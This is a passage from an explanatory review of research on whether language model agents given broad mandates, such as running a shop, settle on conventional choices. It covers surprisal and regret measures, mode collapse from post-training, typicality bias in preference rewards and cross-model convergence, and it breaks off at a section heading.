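# Do open-ended mandates make language model agents default to conventional choices?

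## What counts as an open-ended mandate and a conventional choice

A language model agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to do things like order stock, edit code or send email. Most instructions to such agents are narrow ("fix this failing test"), but some are very broad. Suppose an agent gets a bank account, a web browser and the instruction "Open a shop and make a profit." The instruction sets the goal, but the agent has to decide almost everything else, including what to sell, what to charge, what kind of space to use, whom to hire and what to call the shop. In April 2026 the company Andon Labs opened a similar shop in San Francisco, where an agent had $100,000, a debit card and a mission to turn a profit, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026).

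An open-ended mandate is an instruction that states a broad aim, or none, and leaves most decisions to the agent. A conventional choice is one that is typical, fashionable or backed by credentials. The question is whether agents with open-ended mandates make conventional choices when others would serve the goal better, and whether the breadth of the mandate is the cause. Answering it requires separate measures of how conventional a choice is and how well it serves the goal.

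### How an agent arrives at a choice

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. A program draws a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats, a process called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. At zero, the program always picks the most likely token, and at higher settings it picks unlikely ones more often. The same instruction can therefore produce a stationery shop in one run and a bakery in the next, so a single run is weak evidence of what an agent tends to do.

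A second program, the harness, connects the model to the world. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents in which the model proposes a command, a file edit or a call to an outside service. The harness carries out the proposal and reports the result, and the model then proposes its next step, until the work is done. Each result becomes part of the text from which the model continues, so an early choice, such as the shop's name, can influence later ones.

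Post-training turns a base model, which has learned only to predict text, into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and continues with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward that developers fit to human preferences, and a KL penalty lowers the score as the model moves away from its starting distribution. Post-training is a leading suspected cause of mode collapse, in which a model's outputs concentrate on one or a few answers even though others are as good. One proposed reason is typicality bias, the tendency of human raters to prefer the more familiar of two equally good texts.

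A model's default is what it chooses when neither the instruction nor the surroundings settle the matter. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) gave six models puzzles with several correct solutions, sent each puzzle 32 times, and took the most frequent valid answer as the default. Such a default is a preference and need not reflect a limit on ability. On puzzles with six solutions, the three models they studied most closely gave the rarest solution only 4 to 10% of the time when any of the six was acceptable. When Hou and Tang added facts that ruled out all but one solution, the same models found it 95 to 100% of the time.

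### Open-ended is not the same as underspecified

Much of the related experimental work concerns underspecified requests. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a query as underspecified when the query and its context are not enough to determine the intended sequence of actions. This definition presupposes that the user intends something specific. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a dispatcher who asks for today's delivery routes but omits that one driver must return by 10:00. The dispatcher knows the missing fact, and an agent can get it by asking.

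An owner who wants a profitable shop may have no view on what it should sell. She has handed that decision over and couldn't answer a clarifying question about it. The distinction between an open-ended mandate like hers and an underspecified request blurs in practice, since people discover preferences when they see the result, but it still affects how to judge the agent. An agent does well on an underspecified request if it matches what the person meant, and on an open-ended mandate if it serves the stated goal.

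### Surprisal and regret

A choice is conventional if a large share *p* of a stated reference group, such as people in the same role or other models, makes it. Its surprisal is −log₂ *p* bits. An option that everyone takes has a surprisal of 0 bits, one that half the group takes has 1 bit, and each further bit halves the share. Surprisals add up over independent decisions, so a mandate that contains dozens of them can be given a single total.

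*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) scored 105 language models this way. Each model answered prompts such as "Name a tree" with one word, and its reference group was the pooled answers of all the other models. An answer that no other model gave would have infinite surprisal, so Parikh smoothed the counts. If *n* of the *N* pooled answers match the model's answer, and *V* distinct answers occur in all, the score is −log₂ ((*n* + 1) / (*N* + *V*)).

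The goal-optimal choice is the available option with the highest expected value for the stated goal, given what the agent could know. The regret of a choice is the expected value of the goal-optimal choice minus the expected value of the choice taken. Regret doesn't depend on the outcome, so a poor choice has regret even if it happens to turn out well.

*Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) applies the measure to single steps. Its test worlds are small enough that a solver can calculate the best achievable chance of success given the records an agent has read so far. Subtracting the value of the action the agent then took gives the regret for that step. Reading another record counts as an action, so an agent can incur regret by failing to look something up. The same reasoning applies to exploration, which means trying options of uncertain value to learn which is best. For example, a trial order of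 unusual stock may be the right choice even if it loses money this month.

Low profit on its own is not regret either. In one of the planning tasks that Tang and colleagues built, a candy maker's best attainable profit is $2,800, and it would be $3,250 if the true price of glucose syrup did not apply. But the best blend is the same in both cases, so an agent that never learned the price would lose nothing by its ignorance. (Their regret is a worst-case version: the loss that even the safest plan can incur while a fact remains unknown.)

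### Three shops

The figures in this example are invented. Human founders choose among three shop concepts, and someone knows the expected yearly profit of each.

| Concept | Share of founders | Surprisal | Expected profit | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift shop | 50% | 1.00 bit | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| Café | 30% | 1.74 bits | $30,000 | $15,000 |
| Repair shop | 20% | 2.32 bits | $45,000 | $0 |

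In this example, the conventional choice earns less than the best one. If the profits of the gift shop and the repair shop were swapped, the most conventional choice would be the best, and the oddest would be a mistake that costs $25,000 a year. The swap changes regret, which depends only on what the options are worth, but leaves the surprisals unchanged because they depend only on what founders do. In a real market, regret and surprisal may well correlate, but the sign is hard to guess. A popular concept may be popular because it works, or it may have too many competitors on the same street.

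With the profits in the table, founders have a mean surprisal of 1.49 bits and a mean regret of $17,000. An agent that chose businesses in the same proportions as the founders would match both averages. An agent that always opened a gift shop, the founders' favourite, would have a mean surprisal of 1 bit and a mean regret of $25,000, so it would be more conventional than the founders and earn less on average.

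### Whose convention?

The share of choosers who make a given choice depends on which group is counted, and everyday talk of "the conventional choice" doesn't distinguish between several possible groups. The simplest meaning is the most common human choice, though that depends on which humans are included. Founders with $100,000 opening a shop on an expensive street may choose differently from shop founders in general.

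A median choice exists only where options have an order, as wages do, and it can be rare. Suppose that of 100 founders, 46 pay their staff $18 an hour, 10 pay $22 and 44 pay $26 (these figures are also invented). The median is $22, but only 10% of founders pay it, so its surprisal is 3.3 bits. An agent that chooses $22 is moderate but unconventional by this measure.

A choice is fashionable when a growing share of shops make it. It may be rare among all existing shops but dominant among those that opened this year, so any measure of its share needs a date. An agent's sense of what is fashionable may also be out of date, because its training data end at some point.

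A prestigious choice is one that people admire, or could defend by pointing to a credential, whether or not they make it themselves. Many people who admire independent bookshops would open something else. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) separates approval from behaviour by asking a model, about the same dilemma, whether it is right to report someone, whether people do report, and whether the model itself would. These answers can differ. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) found that models' samples shift from what is statistically likely towards an ideal. An agent with that tendency would tend to choose the admired shop over the common one, and would look more original than it is when compared with what founders actually do.

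A choice can also be conventional because other models make it. Asked to name a country, 66% of the people in Parikh's comparison data, who were American students, named the United States. The models named it twice in 820 answers. That answer therefore has a surprisal of 0.6 bits relative to the students' answers and, before smoothing, about 8.7 bits relative to the models' answers. Agreement among models matters separately because it can produce a monoculture, where the same or similar models make many decisions, so their errors coincide.

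### Four claims and their tests

"Agents default to conventional choices" can mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often presented as evidence for another.

**Concentration** is the claim that an agent's choices cluster on a few options. Researchers can test it by giving the agent the same mandate in many fresh sessions and counting how often it chooses each option. The effective number of options, 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, summarizes the result. The founders in the example have 2.6 out of a possible 3. An agent that opened 28 gift shops, 2 cafés and 2 repair shops in 32 runs would have 1.3. Chance alone can put one option ahead, so the baseline has to allow for that. With two equally likely solutions and 32 requests, Hou and Tang expected the more frequent one to make up about 57% of the results.

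Concentration is not a fault in itself. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts tasks by the kind of variety a user would want. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" should get the same answer every time, while the answer to "Name one Spanish-speaking country" can vary. Opening a shop belongs with the paper's design tasks, which have many solutions that can be only partly checked. Even on such a task, an agent that opened the repair shop in every run would be right each time, despite the complete lack of variety.

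**Match with people** is the claim that the agent's favoured options are also the ones people typically choose. To test it, researchers give the same decision to people in the relevant role and compute the surprisal of the agent's choices under the distribution of people's choices. An agent's choices can be concentrated without matching people's. Counting one vote per model, Parikh found that models and people shared a top answer in only 5 of 14 categories. Parikh notes that this comparison is loose because people listed as many examples as they could, while the models gave a single word. A good human baseline is harder to get for shops and hiring decisions, since few people ever face the agent's exact situation.

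**Loss** is the claim that the agent's choices serve the goal less well than other options would have. Testing it requires a value for the options the agent did not take. Real businesses are least informative here, because a shop's accounts record only the results of the choices it made. Solvers and simulations can value both the options taken and those not taken, but in a simpler world where the experimenter has already decided what works.

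**The effect of breadth** is the claim that a broad mandate makes any of this worse. Testing it requires giving agents the same task under narrow and broad instructions, with everything else fixed. Research on underspecified requests already uses this design. Ji and colleagues wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each of 69 software operations tasks and kept the environment, tools and scoring constant. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, gave research agents full questions and stripped-down versions, and scored both sets of answers against the full question. With the stripped-down questions, the agents gave worse answers and drew their search terms less from the user's wording. In most cases, more of the search terms also had no traceable source, which Wen and colleagues interpret as a sign that the agents relied more on what the model learned in training.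 This suggests that broad mandates might lead to more conventional choices, but learned habits can also be unconventional, and the study did not measure conventionality.

The harness also has to stay fixed or vary systematically. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 48 tasks in seven versions on every pairing of five models with four harnesses. They found that the same change of harness could raise one model's success rate and lower another's.

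Narrow instructions produce agreement simply because they leave fewer answers open. Wigler and Tsfasman (2026), in *Reach Into The CHOIR*, had nine models list ideas in response to 100 prompts. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the models' lists overlapped by 0.24 on average for the narrowest prompts and by 0.03 for the widest. Judged by raw agreement, broad mandates would therefore seem to reduce conventional choices. A test can avoid this problem by adding guidance that narrows the instruction without removing any options. For example, "Estimate the yearly profit of each concept and open the best" still lets the agent choose the business, whereas "Open a bookshop" does not. The agent must also be able to find the same market data with or without the guidance.

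In the three-shop world, suppose the broad mandate yields the 28 gift shops, 2 cafés and 2 repair shops above, and the guided one yields 28 repair shops, 2 gift shops and 2 cafés. Concentration is the same in both conditions, but mean regret falls from about $22,800 to $2,500. The breadth of the mandate would then explain the difference. If agents still mostly choose gift shops under guidance, something other than breadth is the cause. People should get both instructions too, because founders may also favour gift shops when nobody tells them to compare profits, in which case the effect would not be specific to language models.

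## How training concentrates a model on typical answers

In the three-shop example, 50% of founders open gift shops, 30% open cafés and 20% open repair shops. Even if a base model reproduces these proportions when it continues a story about someone opening a shop, an assistant built on that model might still open a gift shop nearly every time. Turning a base model into an assistant takes several stages of training, and researchers disagree about which stage narrows the model's choices most.

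### Prediction and imitation

Training a base model means lowering its loss, −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text. If half of all such stories feature a gift shop, the best predictor gives the gift shop a probability of one half. Training on prediction alone therefore doesn't push a model to favor typical answers more than the text does. However, the frequencies it learns are those in writing, and people may write about opening bookshops more often than they open them.

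Supervised fine-tuning applies the same loss to example answers written by people or other models. A model that imitated its examples perfectly would give the same mix of answers, so this stage's effect on variety depends heavily on who wrote them. If nine in ten examples recommend a gift shop, the model will learn to recommend one about nine times in ten.

### The reward and the KL penalty

RLHF starts from comparisons. Raters see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers fit a reward *r* to their choices. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the chance that a rater prefers reply y to reply y′ as

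1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

Equal rewards mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 means 73%. Reinforcement learning then looks for the distribution π over replies that maximizes

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, usually the model before this stage of training. The KL term is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over replies drawn from π, so it is zero if π and π_ref are the same. The number β sets the penalty for each unit of KL. According to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. At those values, the penalty for giving up variety is small. A model that moved from the 50/30/20 split to gift shops only would have a KL of log 2, about 0.69. Even with β at 0.1, the penalty would be less than 0.07 units of reward.

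The best distribution has a simple form:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The left side is the probability of reply y after ideal training. It is proportional to the reply's probability in the reference model times a factor that grows exponentially with the reply's reward. The sign ∝ means the products must be divided by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one reply to another cannot improve the objective, so r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must have the same value for every reply. Solving for π(y) gives the formula. With β at 0.1, a reply that earns 0.1 more reward than another has its odds against that reply multiplied by 2.7, and one that earns 0.5 more has them multiplied by 148. If all three shops earn the same reward, their shares stay at 50/30/20.

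Many developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. In theory, DPO has the same optimum as training with a separate reward model, so the arguments below apply to it too.

### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, add one assumption to this picture. Psychologists have long found that people like what they have met before, and that text which is easy to process seems truer and better. If raters share these habits, the reward contains a bonus for familiarity:

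r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y)

The term r_true is how useful the reply really is, log π_ref(y) stands in for how typical it is, and α is the strength of the bias. (Zhang and colleagues also include a noise term, which depends only on the prompt and cancels out.) Substituting this reward into the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1. Among equally useful replies, this has the same effect as sampling whole replies at a temperature of 1/γ, which shifts probability toward replies that were already likely. The table applies the formula to the three shops when their true rewards are equal.

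| Setting | γ | Gift shop | Café | Repair shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| α = 0.5, β = 0.5 | 2 | 66% | 24% | 11% |
| α = 0.5, β = 0.1 | 6 | 95% | 4.4% | 0.4% |

In the last row, the effective number of options has fallen from 2.6 to 1.1, even though raters would judge all three equal in merit.

A better option can overcome this, but only if its true reward is much higher. To reach the same share as the gift shop, the repair shop must make up a factor of (0.5/0.2)⁶, or about 244, which requires a true reward about 0.55 higher. Without the bias, a lead of 0.09 would be enough. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a lead of 0.55 means that raters free of typicality bias would prefer the repair shop in 63% of comparisons. If they preferred it in only 60%, it would still end up with a smaller share than the gift shop. Also, r_true measures usefulness as raters judge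 it, and raters who read a business plan do not see the shop's profit.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness scores and tested whether the reply that was more likely under a base model also got the higher helpfulness rating. It did so more often than chance would predict, with an α of 0.57 under one base model and 0.65 under another (each ± 0.07). A reply's chance of winning was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when the difference in likelihood was one standard deviation above the mean than when it was one below. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, α was 0.46 to 0.49. In four other preference datasets, the preferred reply was also the more likely one 54% to 62% of the time, compared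 with the 50% expected by chance. GPT-4 made the judgements in one of the four, so the pattern is not limited to human raters.

However, equally correct replies can differ in quality. A clear, well-organized reply may be both more predictable and more helpful, in which case α partly reflects real quality. Zhang and colleagues also fitted α to the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply. For a 100-token reply, the average is a hundredth of the total, so 0.57 becomes 0.0057 and γ at a β of 0.1 is about 1.06, far below the 6 in the table. Even so, if one 100-token reply has an average log-probability 0.5 higher than another's, the bias multiplies its odds by about 17. The 95% in the table assumes that each shop concept is a one-token answer, so it is not a forecast for a long business plan.

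### The majority effect

A reward can concentrate a model's answers even if raters have no bias at all. Slocum and colleagues consider raters who simply disagree. If a share *p* of them prefers reply y to the only alternative, the optimum is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/β)

This happens because the Bradley–Terry model turns the split into a reward lead of log(p/(1 − p)), and the optimum then divides that lead by β and exponentiates it. With β at 0.1, this raises the odds among raters to the tenth power. If the reference model had no preference, an 80/20 split becomes odds of about a million to one, so the model gives the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time, and a 60/40 split becomes 98% to 2%. Slocum and colleagues point out that this can be useful where disagreement is noise, because the model then acts like a majority vote. In the preference data they trained on, raters disagreed 37% of the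 time, and much of that may be noise.

Typicality bias favours whatever the reference model already found likely, while the majority effect favours whatever most raters prefer. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the repair shop to the gift shop. The reference model's odds are 5 to 2 against the repair shop, but training multiplies the odds in its favour by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which puts it ahead by 23 to 1. The trained model's choices would be highly concentrated and unlike those of most founders. Raters may well reward a shop they admire over one they would open themselves, so the majority effect could favour prestigious choices more than common ones.

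### A target with one peak

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that training with a KL penalty amounts to matching a target distribution, the one that optimizes the penalized objective. If that target has a single peak, a perfect training algorithm will produce a model with a single peak, and better exploration won't prevent it.

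They show that common settings do specify such a target. One is a low β. At 0.001, a reward lead of only 0.01 multiplies an answer's odds by about 22,000. Another is a reward that gives all correct answers the same score, as when a program marks each solution pass or fail. The correct answers then keep the ratios they had in the reference model. If one valid solution was a thousand times rarer than another, it stays that way at any β. Reversing the direction of the KL penalty does not solve the problem either, though intuition suggests it would spread the probability out.

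*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) appears to contradict this result, but the mathematics of the two papers is compatible. The 2025 paper derives from the same optimum that every option with some probability in the reference model keeps some probability, and concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. But if an option's remaining probability is 0.0001%, an owner whose agent opens one shop will almost certainly never see it.

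The optimum is where training would end if it ran to completion. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) examines how probabilities change along the way, in an idealized case where the model only maximizes expected reward. It shows that the log-odds between two outcomes change at a rate equal to the difference in their values of *p* · *a*, where *p* is an outcome's current probability and *a* is its reward minus the current average. Suppose the gift shop and the café each earn a reward of 1 and the repair shop earns 0. At the 50/30/20 split the average is 0.8, so *a* is 0.2 for both the gift shop and the café. Their products are 0.10 and 0.06, so the gift shop's lead over the café grows even though they earn the same reward. It keeps growing as long as the repair shop has some probability. A KL penalty counteracts this,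 and at the optimum with that penalty the gift shop and the café would return to their original ratio of 5 to 3. But training can stop well before that point, and some recipes have no KL penalty.

### Which stage does the narrowing

Early accounts of the problem concerned RLHF. Parikh credits the writer Janus with first describing mode collapse in RLHF-trained models, in a 2022 post. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues reported that RLHF made a model's summaries less varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) note in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that the same study found no meaningful difference for instruction following.

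*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) provides more recent evidence that preference training reduces variety. Liu sampled repeated answers to each question and measured the share of questions for which every answer meant the same thing. For Qwen3-14B, the share was 1.0% in the base version and 28.5% in the assistant version. Parikh cites this work as evidence that the loss of variety occurs during preference optimization, but comparing a base model with a finished assistant doesn't separate that stage from the others in between. The share also varied widely between assistants. It was 5.5% for a small Llama model, 1.0% for a Mistral model and only 0.5% for Tülu 3, which had been through both supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

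Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 are open model families whose developers published a saved copy, or checkpoint, after each stage of training. Parikh gave these checkpoints the prompts from the one-word census and counted how often their answers matched the most common answer of the 105 models in the main study. For OLMo 3.1 32B, 23% of answers matched in the base model, 54% after supervised fine-tuning, 58% after DPO and 57% after reinforcement learning. For Tülu 3, the shares at the same stages were 5%, 22%, 19% and 18%.

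Part of that first jump comes from the base model learning to answer at all, since Parikh had to sample the base models through raw text completion. To avoid this problem, Parikh compared the probabilities that each model gave to about six popular answers per category. The base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56 to 68% of categories, against 17% by chance. Fine-tuning strengthened this existing preference in OLMo 3.1 32B. The model still ranked the most common answer first in 68% of categories, but the favourite's share of the probability rose from 44% to 58%.

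Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found much the same with longer answers. They sampled 50 replies to each of 100 open-ended requests and measured how close in meaning the replies were. In all four model sizes they tested, replies were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, and later training stages made them only slightly more similar. Largely the same prompts produced the most uniform replies at each stage.

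Fortier and colleagues then tested whether fine-tuning could introduce new favourites. They fine-tuned a base model on about a thousand examples, including 30 metaphors, none of them about the five test topics. This brought out favourites for most of those topics, such as "time is a river". When they added a single example that used a topic's existing favourite, its share rose to between 48 and 92%. A single example with an implausible image, such as "time is a sandwich", had no visible effect. They conclude that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify a convergence but not introduce it. Their data qualify this conclusion, because the implausible image did take hold once the training set contained five to seven copies of it.

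Even without further training, the base models converged on a single image when prompted to write like an assistant. When Fortier and colleagues had them complete a bare sentence about time, the images ranged from rubber bands to worms. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the request, Llama 3.1 chose a river in 87% of cases, and OLMo 3 chose a thief in 85%. Text written in the style of a helpful assistant apparently has a narrower range of continuations than text in general, and assistants write almost entirely in that style. However, this evidence covers only metaphors on five topics, and the preferred image sometimes changed between the base model and the finished assistant.

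Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, compare the process to crystallization. According to Parikh's summary, structure first forms around the base model's existing preferences during supervised fine-tuning, then settles during preference training.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) report a less consistent pattern. They followed three versions of OLMo 3 7B that share a base model, and generated 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks. The table shows how much the variety of meaning changed at each training stage, in percentage points of the base model's level.

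| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training but lost their variety at different points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the data. Think's fine-tuning examples came from just two other models, while Instruct's came from a broader mix of sources. The comparison is imperfect because the developers built Instruct on top of the fine-tuned Think checkpoint, and Instruct regained some of the variety that Think had lost.

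The RL-Zero row is some evidence against the view that reinforcement learning is the main cause of lost variety. Its developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, and nearly all the variety survived. The Think version regained a little variety during reinforcement learning, although that stage had no KL penalty. On one set of school mathematics problems, however, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's variety from the Instruct version, as probability gathered on the dominant correct method. This is what one would expect from Sinha and colleagues' argument, and it suggests that the effect is strong where one way of succeeding is already much more likely than the others.

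Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping, because a model also becomes less varied when it stops making mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from narrowing among correct answers, which accounted for 83% of the loss on a test of following precise instructions but 38% on a programming test. For stories, both assistant versions beat the base model in more than 97% of comparisons, but the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. The stories also used a wider range of words than before, so measuring variety by vocabulary would have missed this narrowing.

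In most of the open models studied, the largest loss of variety came during supervised fine-tuning, and in some recipes preference training caused a substantial further loss. This agreement is weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests, because Parikh, Fortier and colleagues, and Karouzos and colleagues all studied OLMo 3. Typicality bias can directly explain only part of the narrowing, because it enters with human preferences and most of the narrowing in these models came earlier. It may also act indirectly. Much of the fine-tuning data came from other assistants that had already been through post-training, so a new model could pick up their bias by imitating their examples, though none of these studies tested this. The leading companies' models may follow a different pattern, which is hard to check because the companies do not publish checkpoints for each stage. *Annotations Mitigate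 Post-Training Mode Collapse* found that the loss of variety worsened with scale, so the problem may not be limited to small models.

### Models can also be too varied

Skobelev and colleagues found that more fine-tuning does not necessarily make a model narrower, which suggests that narrowing is not inherent to fine-tuning. They measure concentration by the chance that two independent replies to the same prompt match, which is 1 divided by the effective number of options. For the founders in the shop example, this chance is 0.38, which is the target for a model. For the agent that opened 28 gift shops in 32 runs, it is 0.77, about twice the target. A model that chose each of three concepts a third of the time would score 0.33, or 0.88 of the target. Skobelev and colleagues call such a model over-dispersed because it is more varied than the people it is supposed to resemble.

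One study fine-tuned four small assistants on people's answers to three large opinion surveys and, separately, on programmers' solutions to coding problems. Before this training, three of the four typically repeated their survey answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the respondents did. On the coding problems, the models' programs were initially 0.74 to 1.64 times as similar to one another as the programmers' were. As the number of human examples grew, both the high and low ratios moved towards 1, the human level.

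This happens because a partly trained model still has consistent errors from its starting point. Random variation between training runs always raises the expected score, but a consistent error can raise or lower it, depending on whether the model gives the target's most popular options too much or too little probability. The model that picks each shop a third of the time gives the gift shop too little, so its choices are too varied. Both kinds of error shrink with enough data. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap between the two scores can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model, so a model that predicts the target almost perfectly must also have almost the right variety.

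Further training can also make a finished assistant's answers more varied. DeepSeek v3.2 was developed from the earlier v3-0324 through further training, without a new base model. Parikh found that the older model gave eight identical answers in 35 of 96 categories, while the newer one did so in 7.

These results show that supervised fine-tuning does not itself make a model's answers less varied, though the data usually used for it may. Examples from thousands of different people teach a model to vary as people do, whereas two million examples from two teacher models do not. But a model can have the right amount of variety and still make the wrong choices. A model that opened repair shops 50% of the time, cafés 30% and gift shops 20% would get exactly the same variety score as the founders.

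### From one reply to a long task

The optimum and its sharpening follow mathematically from their assumptions. The preference for typical text appears in real ratings, and the narrowing of short replies appears in real checkpoints. None of these experiments followed an agent through weeks of running a shop. Parikh says that the census does not cover behaviour over many turns, and Karouzos and colleagues measured only final answers, not the reasoning before them. Applying the results to an agent's decisions requires several further inferences.

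An agent can propose a gift shop in thousands of different wordings, and the probability of that decision is the sum of the probabilities of all of them. Training, however, sharpens the distribution over individual wordings. Suppose the reference model's 50% for gift shops is spread evenly over ten wordings at 5% each, while its 20% for repair shops sits on one stock phrase. With γ at 6, the repair shop becomes about 400 times as likely as the gift shop. Sharpening thus favours the option with the most predictable wording, which need not be the one that most founders choose. This complication affects agents that write plans, but not experiments on one-word answers.

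An agent also receives information as it works, such as rents, supplier prices or last week's sales, which can outweigh a default. Hou and Tang's models almost always found the rare solution once the facts ruled out the others. An agent that looks up the market before it chooses may therefore behave quite differently from a model that answers from memory, if the data clearly favor one option.

Small preferences could add up if nothing intervenes. If an agent makes ten independent decisions and has a 50% chance of choosing the conventional option in each, all ten will be conventional about one time in a thousand. If that chance rises to 95%, all ten will be conventional about 60% of the time, and the agent will often produce the same complete shop. Real decisions, however, are not independent. Choosing a gift shop leads to gift-shop stock and prices, so an early choice, whether conventional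 or unusual, may lead to many later choices of the same kind.

Agent training may also use a different reward in the same formula. If developers score a simulated shop by its profit, r(y) measures the goal directly, and a better concept can score much higher. The familiarity bonus returns if raters judge the agent's plans instead.

It does offer a reason why breadth could matter. Under a narrow instruction, most replies get a low reward, and the remaining differences in reward are large enough to outweigh the reference model's probabilities. "Open a shop" leaves many concepts that a rater would score about equally, so the reference model's probabilities determine which are favored. By this reasoning, broad mandates should bring out defaults more strongly, and an instruction to compare profits should weaken them without removing any options. This prediction comes from a formula about single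 replies, and testing it on agents requires the comparison between broad and guided instructions described earlier.

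## How far models converge, measured against each other and against people

Narrowing within one model is little evidence of monoculture, because other companies' models may have different favorites. If all models had the same favorites, two shop owners who gave the same mandate to agents built on different models would both get, for example, a gift shop, and changing supplier would not help. Researchers therefore have to compare models with one another to detect monoculture, and with people to tell whether the shared favorites are conventional by human standards.

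### Comparing whole replies

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended requests that real users had sent to a chatbot, such as requests for a motto or a product description. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models, drew 50 replies per request from each model at a temperature of 1, and reported 25 of the models in detail.

To compare replies, they converted each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a separate model calculates from a text. Texts with related meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings a and b is

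(a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The similarity score equals 1 when the two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction and is close to 0 for unrelated texts. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity among the 50 replies was above 0.8. Replies from two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. Some replies shared exact wording. Two Qwen models gave the same nine-word motto for a self-help page, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" to advertise phone cases.

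The paper's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted embeddings of the 25 models' 1,250 replies in two dimensions. They described two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

### What a similarity score has to beat

A similarity of 0.8 means little without a null distribution, the range of scores expected if the models did not converge. Two business plans written in response to "Open a shop and make a profit" will both discuss rent, customers and prices, so their embeddings will be fairly similar even if one plan is for a café and the other for a repair shop. To learn whether models choose the same kind of shop, researchers need to know how similar plans for different shops are.

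Jiang and colleagues used random pairs of replies from the whole collection as their baseline, which had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. Nearly all such pairs answer different requests, so replies to the same request will beat this baseline just by staying on topic. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) built a stricter baseline with replies from 43 of the original models. They paired replies to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. They sorted the replies by idea in two ways, once by clustering embeddings and once by having Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 sort them from the text alone.

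| Pairs of replies | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (sorted by Claude) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (sorted by cluster) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same request, all pairs | not reported | 61% |

The last row comes from Jiang and colleagues, who used a sampling method meant to increase variety. The share is at least as high with ordinary sampling.

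Between a fifth and a third of the pairs with different ideas would count as converged at the 0.8 threshold, so much of the original effect comes from answering the same request. A real effect remains, because pairs in general pass 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The stricter baseline may also understate convergence, because a style shared by all models would make replies with different ideas more similar too.

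Similarity is also a weak guide to whether two replies share an idea. Given one pair that shares an idea and one that does not, the first pair has the higher similarity about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Another of the original measurements has the same problem. Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar replies to each request and found that they came from about eight models on average. If every model had its own distinct answers, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 replies drawn at random from the pool would come from about 22 models. Eight is between the two, and nobody has measured the figure for 25 writers who think independently.

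### One dominant metaphor

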